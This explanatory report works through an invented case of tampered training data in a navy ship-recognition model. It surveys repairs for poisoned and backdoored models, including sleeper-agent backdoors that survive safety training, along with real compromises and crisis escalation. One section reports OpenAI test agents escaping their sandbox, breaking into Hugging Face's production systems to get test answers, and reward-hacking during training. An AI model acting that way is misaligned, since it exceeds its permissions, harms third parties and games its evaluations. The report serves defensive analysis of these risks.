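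Deleting too much before retraining is therefore safer than deleting too little. Li and colleagues found that retraining still worked well when many of the deleted examples were clean, whereas some faster repair methods lost a lot of accuracy. In the second version of the ship case, if the contractor's account could edit only its own 30,000 images, the engineers could drop all of them and train on the other 170,000. If the account could edit everything and there is no backup, they have no images they know are clean.

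Even with clean data, the new model will behave differently from the old one in ways unrelated to the tampering, because results vary between training runs. The navy's test results for the April model therefore do not carry over. Neither do the settings that engineers tuned to it, such as the confidence threshold for raising an alarm, or the crew's sense of which mistakes to expect. The retrained model may have the same overall accuracy but be worse on one class of patrol boat, so the testers have to check for this.

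### Fine-tuning on clean data

To attempt a repair by fine-tuning, engineers keep the April weights and train them further on images they trust. This requires a set of clean images but no list of the altered ones, and it takes a fraction of the original computing.

Further training on clean data works fairly well against general damage. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024), 1,250 poisoned pictures cut an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Ten more passes over the clean pictures, a tenth as many as in the original training, raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without the poison.

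Backdoors are harder to remove. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good examples, training that rewards answers people prefer, and *adversarial training*, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond badly to them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find but did not remove it.

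In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six language models and then trained the models on clean text for only 20 steps. The backdoors worked as well as before. Souly and colleagues did see backdoors weaken over longer training, but at rates they could not explain. A developer could not have relied on clean data to remove the backdoors in either case.

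But Bouger and colleagues also found that training a model to ignore one trigger could disable other backdoors. In a model with 8 billion weights, removing the backdoor that switched text to German also suppressed the one for French. Two backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", were exceptions and survived almost intact when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds.

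This suggests a repair that doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger. The engineers plant a backdoor of their own, then train it away and hope this also removes the attacker's. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) reports that this sharply reduced three unknown backdoors in one language model. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried it on AI agents whose backdoors made them delete files or transfer money. Planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In other runs the old trigger set off the new behaviour instead. After the researchers trained the second backdoor away, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

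These results give some reason to be less pessimistic than *Sleeper Agents*, but a navy could not safely act on them yet. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four original backdoors together, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Traces of the original trigger also remained in the middle layers of a repaired model they examined, even though it behaved normally. All these experiments used language models, not image classifiers. The researchers could also check whether the original backdoor was gone because they had planted it themselves. The navy's engineers could confirm the removal of their own backdoor, but they would have only an average success rate from other people's attacks to estimate whether the intruder's was gone too.

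### Machine unlearning

*Machine unlearning* adjusts a model's weights to cancel the influence of chosen training examples without retraining from the start. Engineers need a list of the examples to cancel. One simple method runs training in reverse on those examples to raise the model's loss on them. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) corrected false labels in about 10 seconds with its fastest methods, compared with more than 15 minutes for retraining, but no method completely removed their effect. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that attackers can use poisoned data to slow some unlearning methods down.

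Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods under favorable conditions, giving each the complete list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing used in the original training. They applied the methods to an image classifier poisoned with Witches' Brew and to a language model that misjudged film reviews containing a trigger word. None completely removed either attack.

Two explanations have been proposed for why a short repair may not remove poisoning, and both were checked on much simpler models. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a short repair does not go far enough. The second is that poisoned examples move the weights almost at right angles to the direction in which clean examples push, so training on clean data does little to undo the damage. This would also explain why clean fine-tuning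 restores accuracy but leaves a targeted attack in place.

The usual check on unlearning, which tests whether an outsider could still tell that an example had been in the training set, can miss the failure. Most of the eight methods did well on this check, but a more sensitive one, based on noise that the researchers had added to the training pictures, found traces of the deleted examples with all eight. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on false labels and backdoors, again with all the poisoned data identified, and found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack.

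With an incomplete list, unlearning can nevertheless beat retraining. Goel and colleagues tested a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening, which calculates a ratio for each weight *i*:

rᵢ = (how sensitive the loss on the listed examples is to weight i) / (how sensitive the loss on the other examples is to weight i)

The method shrinks each weight whose ratio exceeds a threshold, by an amount that depends on the ratio. It disabled the white-patch backdoor when the researchers had found only 10% of the altered pictures, but in one of the models it also cut accuracy on other pictures by about 9 percentage points. It failed completely against the swapped labels. According to the researchers, the results differ because a backdoor depends mostly on a few weights, with ratios as high as 800, while the confusion between two classes is spread over many weights, none with a ratio above 200.

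REM, the 2025 method from Schoepf and colleagues, handles both cases better. It adds spare neurons to the network, directs what the network learned from the altered pictures into those neurons, and then deletes them. The researchers tested it with three kinds of false label and with lists that contained between 10% and 100% of the altered pictures. On average, the repaired model labelled 81% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 54% for retraining and 35% for no repair. It was as accurate on clean pictures as the retrained model. Retraining is therefore not always the best available repair, at least when the list is incomplete. The tests used small image models and did not include attacks with correct labels, such as Witches' Brew.

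It is unclear which of these results applies to the navy's case. Its 300 tenders relabelled as tankers look like the swapped labels, which Selective Synaptic Dampening could not fix. But if the model learned to make the mistake only under that one harbour's lighting, the change is closer to a backdoor, which the method could fix.

Repair is much easier once the engineers know the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used recovered triggers and 512 ordinary prompts to repair language models that write by filling in blanks. The attacks' average success rate fell from 95% to 1%, and the models' usefulness barely changed. Finding the trigger can save time later, even if the search takes most of a day.

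### Withdrawing the model

The commander can withdraw the model without knowing anything about the tampering, but needs to know whether the fallback works. If the navy designed and practised a fallback in advance, the switch may take only hours. The remaining doubt is whether the people and the older system can do the job. Analysts who have relied on the model since April may be slower than they were before, and there may be too few of them to watch every camera.

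Withdrawal also doesn't correct what the model has already produced. In an invented scenario from IAPS, a company discovers that its coding assistant has been compromised for nine months, and its users then have to rewrite all the software it touched. The navy would have less to redo. If the April model has been logging ships for weeks, some of the "tankers" in the commander's records may be tenders, and someone has to look at those pictures again whichever response she chooses.

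She can also stop using the model for part of its work. It could go on sorting fishing boats while people identify everything it labels a tanker. How safe this is depends on how well the engineers have guessed what the intruder was after.

### A timetable for 72 hours

Suppose the navy has the log and the backup, as in the first version of the ship case. The durations below are assumptions chosen to show how the steps fit together, and a real navy would have to measure its own.

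- Establishing from the records which images changed and when takes 24 hours.
- Restoring the backup and setting up a training machine that the intruder could not have reached takes 6 hours.
- Full training takes 10 hours. Fine-tuning or unlearning takes 1 hour, a tenth as long.
- Testing a new or repaired model takes 20 hours, and rechecking the February model takes 8.
- Installing a model on the ship takes 6 hours.
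- Switching to the fallback takes 4 hours.

If the engineers wait for the records before they train anything, the responses become available at these times:

| Response | Hours | Ready at hour | Main doubt left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 4 | 4 | Speed and skill of the analysts |
| February model | 8 + 6, then wait for the records | 24 | Ships and cameras added since; start date of the tampering |
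| Fine-tuning on clean data | 24 + 6 + 1 + 20 + 6 | 57 | A backdoor may survive |
| Machine unlearning | 24 + 6 + 1 + 20 + 6 | 57 | A backdoor may survive; other answers may get worse |
| Retraining on the backup | 24 + 6 + 10 + 20 + 6 | 66 | Whether the backup is clean |

All five fit within the deadline, but the quick repairs save only nine hours over retraining because the records and tests take most of the time. The repairs also have a serious drawback, since the engineers would still be looking for a backdoor in the repaired model. Retraining leaves only six hours to spare, and it misses the deadline if training takes more than 16 hours. If the new model fails its tests at hour 60, a second attempt would not be ready until hour 96.

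The engineers can gain time by restoring the backup immediately and starting to train before the records are complete. The retrained model would then be ready at hour 42. If it failed its tests at hour 36, a second attempt would finish at exactly hour 72. However, the backup might have been made after the first alteration, in which case they would have wasted some machine time. The retrained model also would not have been trained on any pictures the navy added after the backup.

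The commander could combine the responses, using the fallback from hour 4, adding the February model at hour 24 with people checking the new frigate, and switching to the retrained model if it passes. If the April model has a 30% chance of having a backdoor, as estimated earlier, and the backup has a 10% chance of being tainted, the retrained model has a 3% chance of having the backdoor, even if a tainted backup would always reproduce it. The April model would still have an 8% chance after a clean result from the better test.

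In the second version of the case, there is no log and no backup. If the account could edit all 200,000 images, the commander is left with the fallback and, provided it predates the six weeks in which the stranger had the password, the February model. Any repair of the April model would have to be made without a list of altered images.

A headquarters with a large language model is even worse off if the tampering reached the first stage of training. If that stage took 60 days, repeating it would take too long, and even a repair that used a tenth of the computing would take six days. If the altered text entered only during fine-tuning, the headquarters can fine-tune the untouched base model again, which may take no longer than retraining the ship classifier.

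## What happened after real compromises of machine-learning development?

No public incident quite matches the navy's invented case. Real compromises have hit the software, servers, files and training runs that machine-learning teams depend on, and investigators usually learned what an intruder had touched well before they learned what harm the intruder had done. Nobody has published proof that tampering in any of the incidents below changed how a finished model behaves. The closest case is a dispute among antivirus companies, some of whose products did start to flag harmless files.

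| Case | What someone altered or reached | Proven change in a model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Code in a software update | No model involved |
| PyTorch, 2022 | A package installed with test versions | No |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Servers, credentials and private code | No |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Training code and, allegedly, weights | No, though training runs suffered |
| Beijing games data, 2024 | Training material and models, deleted | No |
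| VirusTotal, reported 2015 | Harmless files made to look malicious | Antivirus products misjudged files; the culprit is disputed |

### SolarWinds, the comparison from ordinary software

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. In 2020 intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid code in Orion's updates. Customers began to receive it in March, and nobody noticed until the security firm FireEye investigated a theft from its own network. FireEye announced the theft on 8 December and published an analysis of the code on 13 December, including which file held it, how it stayed inactive for up to two weeks and how it then contacted its operators. SolarWinds released a clean version within days.

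Working out the damage took far longer. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed the bad updates, but the intruders went on to exploit only some of them. In February 2021 the White House said that nine federal agencies and about 100 companies had been compromised, and it expected the investigation to go on for months. At the end of July the Justice Department added that the intruders had got into email accounts at 27 US attorneys' offices.

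A team that finds altered training data has to do the same slow work of tracing everyone who relied on the product, but without a quick first answer like FireEye's.

CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, reported that the intruders' tool waited on the machine that built Orion, replaced one source file during the build and then restored the original. Because the intruders had not changed the stored source code, engineers who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. A training script could be swapped the same way, so a hash of the stored script is weaker evidence against tampering than a hash of the script that the training run loaded.

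### A malicious package in PyTorch's test version

PyTorch is a free library that many teams use to build and train models, and its developers publish a new test version every night. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed a test version on Linux with the usual installer also got a malicious package with the same name as one of PyTorch's own components. The PyTorch team learned of the package on 30 December and published a warning the next day.

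The team could judge the harm by examining the package, as FireEye had done with Orion. The package collected details of the user's computer, access keys and small files from the home folder, and sent them to an outside server. It ran only if a program explicitly loaded it, and the regular releases of PyTorch were unaffected. Someone claiming to own the package said they had meant no harm and had deleted the data, which outsiders could not check.

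Nothing suggests that the package altered anyone's model, but the warning settled that question only for PyTorch's own code. Each affected user still had to find out what the stolen keys gave access to. If the keys opened a server that held training images, a thief could have changed the images weeks after the user deleted the package, so the period under suspicion would last until the user replaced the keys.

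### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people publish models, datasets and small applications. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents ran on several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had, for the test, made less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Their task was to find and exploit software flaws. They escaped their test environment, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and broke in to get them.

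They entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July. Three days later it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which said it had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, and that it had "verified clean" its published packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run). The first claim is weaker because it depends on how well the company searched, and the disclosure does not describe its search of the hosted files.

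Hugging Face's responders had unusually good records because they recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base, and matched them with the company's logs. They then used language models to read more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of the days they would have expected. Commercial models refused the task because the logs were full of real attack commands, so the company ran an open model on its own machines.

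*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later summary that put the claim more firmly. According to the summary, the agents had opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the test, and no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected. Hugging Face based this on the roughly 17,600 actions it had been able to recover.

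The agents could have done more than they did, since they obtained write permissions to source code (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that reached its users, and no writes to its database from the machines it examined, but this does not show that nobody could have made such changes. Dubach also lists the corrections the company made as it learned more, one of which concerned dates. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face for only about two and a half. That difference could decide whether a model downloaded that week was suspect.

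It took longer to settle on an estimate of what the agents had accessed than to reach a conclusion about the models. OpenAI's technical report came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the intrusion ended. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes it, the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

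Hugging Face's task was easier than the navy's in one respect, because it mostly stored models that other people had trained and so mainly had to check whether the files had changed. The agents also seem to have wanted answers to a test and had no obvious reason to alter anyone's model, whereas an intelligence service with the same permissions might have had one.

OpenAI's investigators found that during one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got credit for completing the task. OpenAI concluded that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the breach. This was not tampering in the usual sense, because no intruder had touched the training data, but it is the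 clearest evidence in these cases that a fault in training affected what models learned. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue.

### The ByteDance intern

The ByteDance case is closer to the navy's, because someone inside the organisation interfered with training itself. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024. In October, according to Lv's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, ByteDance confirmed that he had disrupted a model's training but claimed no impact on the project or the company's businesses. In November, it told its staff that he had written and altered code in June and July to attack a research project's training, because he was unhappy with how the team shared out its computers. TechNode (2024) reported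 that the company was suing him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and maintained that its official projects were unaffected.

The intern describes more limited interference. On a podcast in October 2026, he said he had used a program written by GPT to stop or freeze another intern's jobs about five times over ten days, because that intern was taking other people's computing time. He accepts that he broke the rules but denies poisoning anything.

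On the day of the podcast, five former colleagues published a much larger accusation under their own names. *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅, summarises it. They say the interference began in March 2024 with an image-generation project called LlamaGen, when someone mixed random noise into the weights of the language model that turned written descriptions into numbers for training. From April, they say, the target was Goku, a video-generation project. They report finding files in the intern's directory that reversed the direction of training, so that each step made the errors larger, and others that doubled the size of each step while the logs showed normal values.

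Some of the alleged changes would have made the damage hard to investigate. Training programs shuffle the data in an order set by a fixed number, so that engineers can replay a bad run to find the cause. According to the former colleagues, the intern replaced that number with the current time, which made every run different. He also allegedly made a machine skip synchronising with the others on rare occasions, which froze the whole job and could look like a faulty computer. If the navy's intruder had made the same changes, the navy's engineers could not have trusted their attempts to reproduce the April run.

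虎嗅's *双面田柯宇* (2026) notes that these claims come from one side and that the intern had not responded to the technical details. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技, checked some of the signatories' public profiles and found that two were joint first authors of the Goku paper. This supports the document's authenticity but not every allegation in it. A court has ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, and ByteDance has appealed.

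The two timelines lead to different lists of suspect models. A model whose training finished in May 2024 is safe from this interference if ByteDance's timeline is right, but may not be if the former colleagues' timeline is. In its reported statements, ByteDance gives a conclusion about its main models but doesn't describe the checks behind it. The detailed evidence came from former employees, more than two years after the events.

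Nobody has published a test showing that a finished ByteDance model behaves differently because of the interference. The former colleagues mostly describe damage to training runs in progress. Reversed training would ruin a model so badly that it should show up in ordinary accuracy scores. The noise is more worrying, because the LlamaGen team could have checked every line of its own code and still have trained on bad input from a borrowed model.

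Cruder damage is easier to notice. In September 2024, an engineer at a Beijing technology company deleted 89 terabytes from a server, including years of training material and models for making games. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours and stopped the deletion, by which time the training system no longer worked. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed. By contrast, the former ByteDance colleagues allege that the intern interfered for more than four months before being caught on 30 July.

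### The allegation about VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website where anyone can submit a file and see which antivirus products consider it malicious. Antivirus companies also use its data to improve their products, so a false sample uploaded by one participant can mislead many others.

In August 2015, Reuters reported allegations by two former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. They said that for years the company had taken common, harmless files, added code that made them look infected and uploaded them anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals' antivirus software that learned from these samples would then, they said, delete or disable the genuine files on customers' computers. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets.

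Kaspersky denied ever running a secret campaign to trick competitors, and said that it had itself suffered from false samples uploaded by an unknown party in 2012. It acknowledged a public experiment in 2010, in which it created 20 harmless files and had its own product label ten of them as malicious. Within about ten days, as many as 14 other companies were flagging the same ten files. The experiment shows how readily companies copied each other's verdicts, but not who made the later false samples.

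Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's anti-malware research, told Reuters that in March 2013 customers began to complain that Microsoft's product was treating printer code as dangerous. His team took about six hours to find the cause, a near-identical file that someone had altered to look malicious. Over the following months they found hundreds and eventually thousands of such files. Because Microsoft had both the wrong answers and the altered files that caused them, this case offers better evidence of changed behaviour than any of the others. Batchelder did not blame Kaspersky. The reports do not establish how much of the faulty detection came from machine learning and how much from rules written by engineers or simpler programs.

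Finding the cause of one complaint did not show that the rest of the shared data was sound. Suppose several allied navies pool their labelled ship pictures, and one learns that a partner may have planted false labels. The others would have to recheck every picture that partner had supplied, and perhaps every picture it had handled, even if the partner denied the charge and nobody proved it. A false accusation could cause nearly as much work as a true one if people believed it.

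### Military systems

No military appears to have publicly confirmed that someone tampered with the training data of one of its systems. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a military has good reasons to keep such an incident secret. The attacker would learn from an announcement that the tampering had worked, or at least been found. An attack built to stay hidden until a particular ship appeared might also have gone unnoticed.

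Outsiders revealed several of the civilian cases. FireEye found the code in SolarWinds' product, Reuters published the former Kaspersky employees' allegations, and former ByteDance staff published files that the company had not released. A navy that found altered training images would probably classify the evidence, and the contractor might be the only outsider who knew.

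## How could an unresolved compromise affect decisions in a military crisis?

There is no publicly confirmed case of tampering in a military model, so evidence about how leaders would react comes almost entirely from forecasts, scenario studies and one table-top exercise. The main exception is a 2026 episode in which an AI error, not known to involve tampering, nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

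The navy's commander has a smaller decision to make than a head of government would, and she can work out much of it with arithmetic.

### When to use a suspect model

The commander has to choose between the April model and the fallback. Suppose a sound model is worth 1 unit more to her than the fallback, because it searches more sea each day. If the model fails, she does 9 units worse than she would have done with the fallback, because a hostile tender gets past her and she may lose a ship. These numbers are invented. With p for the chance of failure, her average gain from using the model is:

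(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

The gain is positive only if p is below 10%. In general, she should use the model if the chance of failure is below:

gain if sound / (gain if sound + loss if it fails)

The earlier estimates can now be compared with that threshold, assuming for the moment that the enemy would trigger any backdoor that exists.

| Model | Chance of a backdoor | Average gain over the fallback |
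|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the backup | 3% | +0.7 |
| April model, passed by a test that detects 80% of backdoors | 8% | +0.2 |
| April model, passed by a test that detects 30% of backdoors | 24% | −1.4 |

The April model's two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The engineers report a clean result in both cases, and the right order depends on a detection rate they know only roughly.

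If the enemy had only a 40% chance of getting the trigger in front of the camera, the 24% chance of a backdoor would mean a 9.6% chance of failure, just under the threshold. But the commander would need a good reason to believe the 40% figure, because the enemy chooses when to show the trigger and would probably save it for when missing a ship would do the most harm.

The threshold also depends on how good the fallback is. If there are too few analysts to watch every camera, a sound model might be worth 3 units more than the fallback instead of 1. The threshold would then be 25%, and she could use the April model even at 24%. If a sound model were still worth only 1 unit more but a failure would do 99 units of harm, the threshold would be 1%, and even the retrained model would be too risky to use.

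### How doubt could lead to a first strike

This rule only covers how the commander watches the sea. More worryingly, finding the tampering could change what her government does to the rival.

Hoffman made this argument about machine-learning cyber defences, which detect intruders on a network and might one day reconfigure it to stop them. He called his paper a possible worst case and a speculative forecast. It assumes that such defences will become good enough for the leading powers to rely on and that the known weaknesses of machine learning will persist. He did not try to assess how likely either assumption was. When he wrote, most of these systems did narrow tasks in support of human staff.

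In one scenario, a state in a crisis finds that an intruder has been inside the environment where it trains its defences. It cannot quickly tell whether the intruder now knows how to defeat them. Its leaders believe, as many strategists do, that cyberattacks work best by surprise, so they expect any attack from their rival to come early and start to consider attacking first.

The 2023 brief from CSET extended the argument to AI that informs military and political decisions, and described three ways its failure could escalate a conflict. Accidental escalation happens when an operation that uses AI, or interferes with an enemy's AI, causes unforeseen failures. Inadvertent escalation happens when an insecure, badly trained or misapplied system gives leaders bad information. Deliberate escalation is the only one that depends on someone discovering a compromise. It happens when leaders who discover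 one doubt that their critical capabilities will work or survive, and choose to act while they still can.

For a discovery to lead to deliberate escalation, five things have to be true:

1. A capability that leaders regard as critical depends on the system.
2. Someone discovers the compromise during the crisis.
3. Engineers cannot settle its effect before leaders must decide.
4. Leaders plan for the worst.
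5. Acting early looks better than waiting.

If each of the five steps had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would be true about 3% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an argument can be reasonable at every step and still describe a rare event. There is also a serious objection to each step.

### Does anything critical depend on the system?

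Militaries have fallbacks that may limit the effect of a compromise. The invented navy can return to human analysts within four hours. Nuclear early warning has a stronger safeguard. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a paper on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), notes that the United States requires two systems to detect an attack independently. Under that rule, one tampered model should not be able to create a false warning alone.

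However, a fallback can become less reliable over time. Analysts lose practice once a model does their work, and two warning systems are no longer independent if engineers trained both on the same altered data. A suspect model is also harder to remove after engineers have merged its output with other sources, because an officer looking at the combined picture can't tell which parts came from the model.

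Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military has already used the Maven Smart System, an AI decision-support system, for targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran. This step of the argument requires that the military could not have managed without the system, and the report doesn't show that.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* takes a position between these. The council, a US think tank, worked with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist and drew on expert interviews, an off-the-record workshop in Washington and scenario exercises. The report argues that military AI has the same kinds of vulnerabilities as existing cyber systems, but that the consequences differ once operations depend on it. On that view, the navy's danger depends less on the 2,000 altered images than on how much the navy has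 let its other skills lapse.

### Would the discovery come in the crisis, and stay unresolved?

A state is more likely to discover a compromise during a crisis. A navy that expects a fight checks its systems more thoroughly, so it may find old intrusions that it had missed. Hoffman adds that states have stronger reasons to break into each other's networks once a crisis begins. A state might find an intrusion that took place months before the crisis and mistake it for preparation for an imminent attack.

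Whether the doubt lasts depends on the records. With a log and a clean backup, the navy's engineers could have a retrained model aboard within the 72 hours. Without a log or a backup, they might never find out what the tampering did. A head of government who had to decide within six hours would be in nearly the same position either way.

Hoffman also worried that an intruder might copy the model without altering anything. The attacker could then take their time searching the copy for natural flaws like the one in Cylance's antivirus product. In that case, the navy's hash comparison would show every image intact, and the engineers would have no tampering to undo. Retraining might not help much either, since an input that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task.

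In the navy's case, the engineers should check who downloaded the model as well as who edited the images. A state can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack, because both leave the same traces.

### Would leaders assume the worst?

The attacker, too, may not know whether the backdoor works. Whoever altered the navy's images did so before the April training run and may never have seen the finished model. Training runs also vary by chance, so even an attacker who knew the navy's exact procedure could not be sure how often the backdoor would work. Relying on it in battle without being able to test it would be a large risk.

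Attacks are also hard to carry out at sea. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the US research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks that hide an object from a model by altering its input. They found many of these attacks operationally infeasible because they require too much knowledge of the model and impractical ways of delivering the altered input. Older methods that don't rely on fooling AI can be cheaper and often work better. Combining several kinds of sensor also weakens the attacks.

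That study was about inputs to a finished model, so its conclusion only partly applies to tampering with training data. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses the trigger, and so needs to know less about the finished model. Someone still has to put the marking on the tender's deck, and the navy's camera has to see it from a usable angle in usable weather. These requirements are a reason to think the enemy would not always manage to trigger a backdoor, but the study gives no figure the commander could use in her calculation.

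The attacker may doubt that the backdoor works, but the navy can't rely on that doubt because it doesn't know whether the attacker also stole the finished model and tested the backdoor in private. Leaders responsible for a country's survival may therefore treat a possible failure as certain.

The discovery can also put pressure on the attacker. Hoffman notes that an attack tailored to one version of a defence may stop working when the defence changes, which tempts the attacker to use it before then. A rival that learns the navy has found the altered images would know that its backdoor has perhaps three days left. If the navy has already withdrawn the model, the rival can no longer use the backdoor and has no reason to hurry. Switching promptly to the fallback might therefore make the rival less likely to rush an attack, as well as protect the fleet, though nobody seems to have tested this.

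### Would striking first look better than waiting?

The same kind of arithmetic shows how much work doubt does at this step. Suppose leaders believe that a war would cost them 100 units if they struck first. It would cost 110 if the rival struck first and their defences held, and 200 if the rival struck first and their defences failed. Peace costs nothing. All these numbers are invented. If w is the chance that the rival attacks while they wait, and p the chance that their defences fail, waiting costs on average:

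w × [(1 − p) × 110 + p × 200]

Striking first costs 100, since it makes war certain. Striking looks cheaper when w is greater than 100 / (110 + 90p).

| What leaders believe about their defences | Chance of war above which striking first looks cheaper |
|---|---|
| Certainly sound | 91% |
| 24% chance of failure | 76% |
| Certain to fail | 50% |
| Certain to fail, but a fallback limits the cost to 130 | 77% |

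Doubt about the model lowers the probability of war at which leaders would strike first, but even the most frightened leaders in the table would have to think war at least as likely as not. This fits the CSET brief, which expects deliberate escalation only if conflict already appears imminent. A 24% chance that the model has failed lowers the threshold by 15 percentage points, and treating that chance as a certainty lowers it by 26. A working fallback reverses most of this effect, even for leaders who assume that the model has failed.

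The table assumes that the first strike doesn't need the suspect system. If the navy has to use its ship model to find the rival's fleet, a failure would spoil its own attack too. Adding the same 90 units to the loss from striking when the model fails puts the bar for striking at 92% for a 24% chance of failure, almost the same as when there is no doubt about the model. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that only defend, such as those Hoffman wrote about, and weaker for a model that helps to choose targets. The table also leaves out leaders' options other than striking and waiting, such as moving ships out of range.

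Hoffman acknowledges that cyber operations have rarely provoked a forceful response. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, likewise finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. If states have put up with decades of intrusions, it is not obvious why tampering involving 2,000 photographs would lead them to war.

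That record is reassuring about retaliation but less informative about fear, because leaders in the scenario would strike to avoid losing a coming war, not to punish an intrusion. Most past intrusions were also acts of spying or subversion well short of war. Hoffman draws on the scholars Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, who argue that whatever has restrained cyber competition may not do so in a crisis. Sulmeyer expects the record to become a worse guide because AI will ease the shortage of human experts, the main limit on cyber operations so far.

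The Atlantic Council's study supports the sceptics, concluding that escalation will continue to depend on effects on the ground, such as the choice of target, physical damage and casualties, rather than on whether a system uses AI. Altered training images cause no casualties unless they lead a model to misread something. The study acknowledges, however, that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for people to misjudge each other.

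### What players did when they suspected poisoned data

Doubt might also make leaders hesitate. The best evidence on this is an exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran for the US State Department at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The project also included expert discussions and two workshops, and its participants were senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office, as well as AI industry researchers, among others.

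In the exercise, players advised a national leader through a crisis among four fictional countries. The organisers added AI in stages. The players first decided whether to adopt it, then faced a rival that was doing the same. Later rounds introduced a single merged data stream, an AI adviser for the leader, an attack on that adviser and finally AI in targeting.

Players feared data poisoning throughout and repeatedly asked how they could know it had not already happened, especially when they had to rely on a single system that merged many sources. After a suspected breach, some wanted to go back to the last trusted datasets, and then asked whether that was technically possible. For the navy, going back would depend on having a backup.

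Players in the exercise discounted the AI systems' output and put more confidence in human sources. Wehsener and colleagues warn that a loss of credibility could lead policymakers to distrust a system when it is right and trust it when it is wrong. They describe a "liar's dividend", the advantage an attacker gains once the victim no longer knows what to believe, and say it can lead to paralysis or inadvertent escalation. So the exercise doesn't favour the argument for attack over the argument for caution.

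Some players were willing to keep the systems running during the crisis and measure their accuracy, though not all of these players were comfortable acting on the results. A technical participant distinguished between using an algorithm to suggest ideas that people then check and using it to confirm ideas that people already have. The commander could take the first approach with the April model by having an analyst check every ship it flags, but this would miss a tender that the model has learned to ignore.

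A single exercise with invented countries cannot show how often real leaders would behave in these ways. The organisers also thought that the AI researchers taking part had shaped the result by asking the right questions, and that decision-makers with little technical background would probably have played it very differently. The people in a real crisis meeting may also have little technical background.

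### The false report about a Chinese ship

The real episode took place in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, when an intelligence report circulated through the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

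The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes CNN's account in more detail. An analyst at a US special operations command gave a chatbot a mix of classified signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as an intelligence report, which the military distributed. Troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials checked the intelligence more closely and found the mistake.

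CNN relied on four unnamed people, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon and the command did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while the Indian Express attributes it to the chatbot. Both may be right, since the analyst passed on what the chatbot produced.

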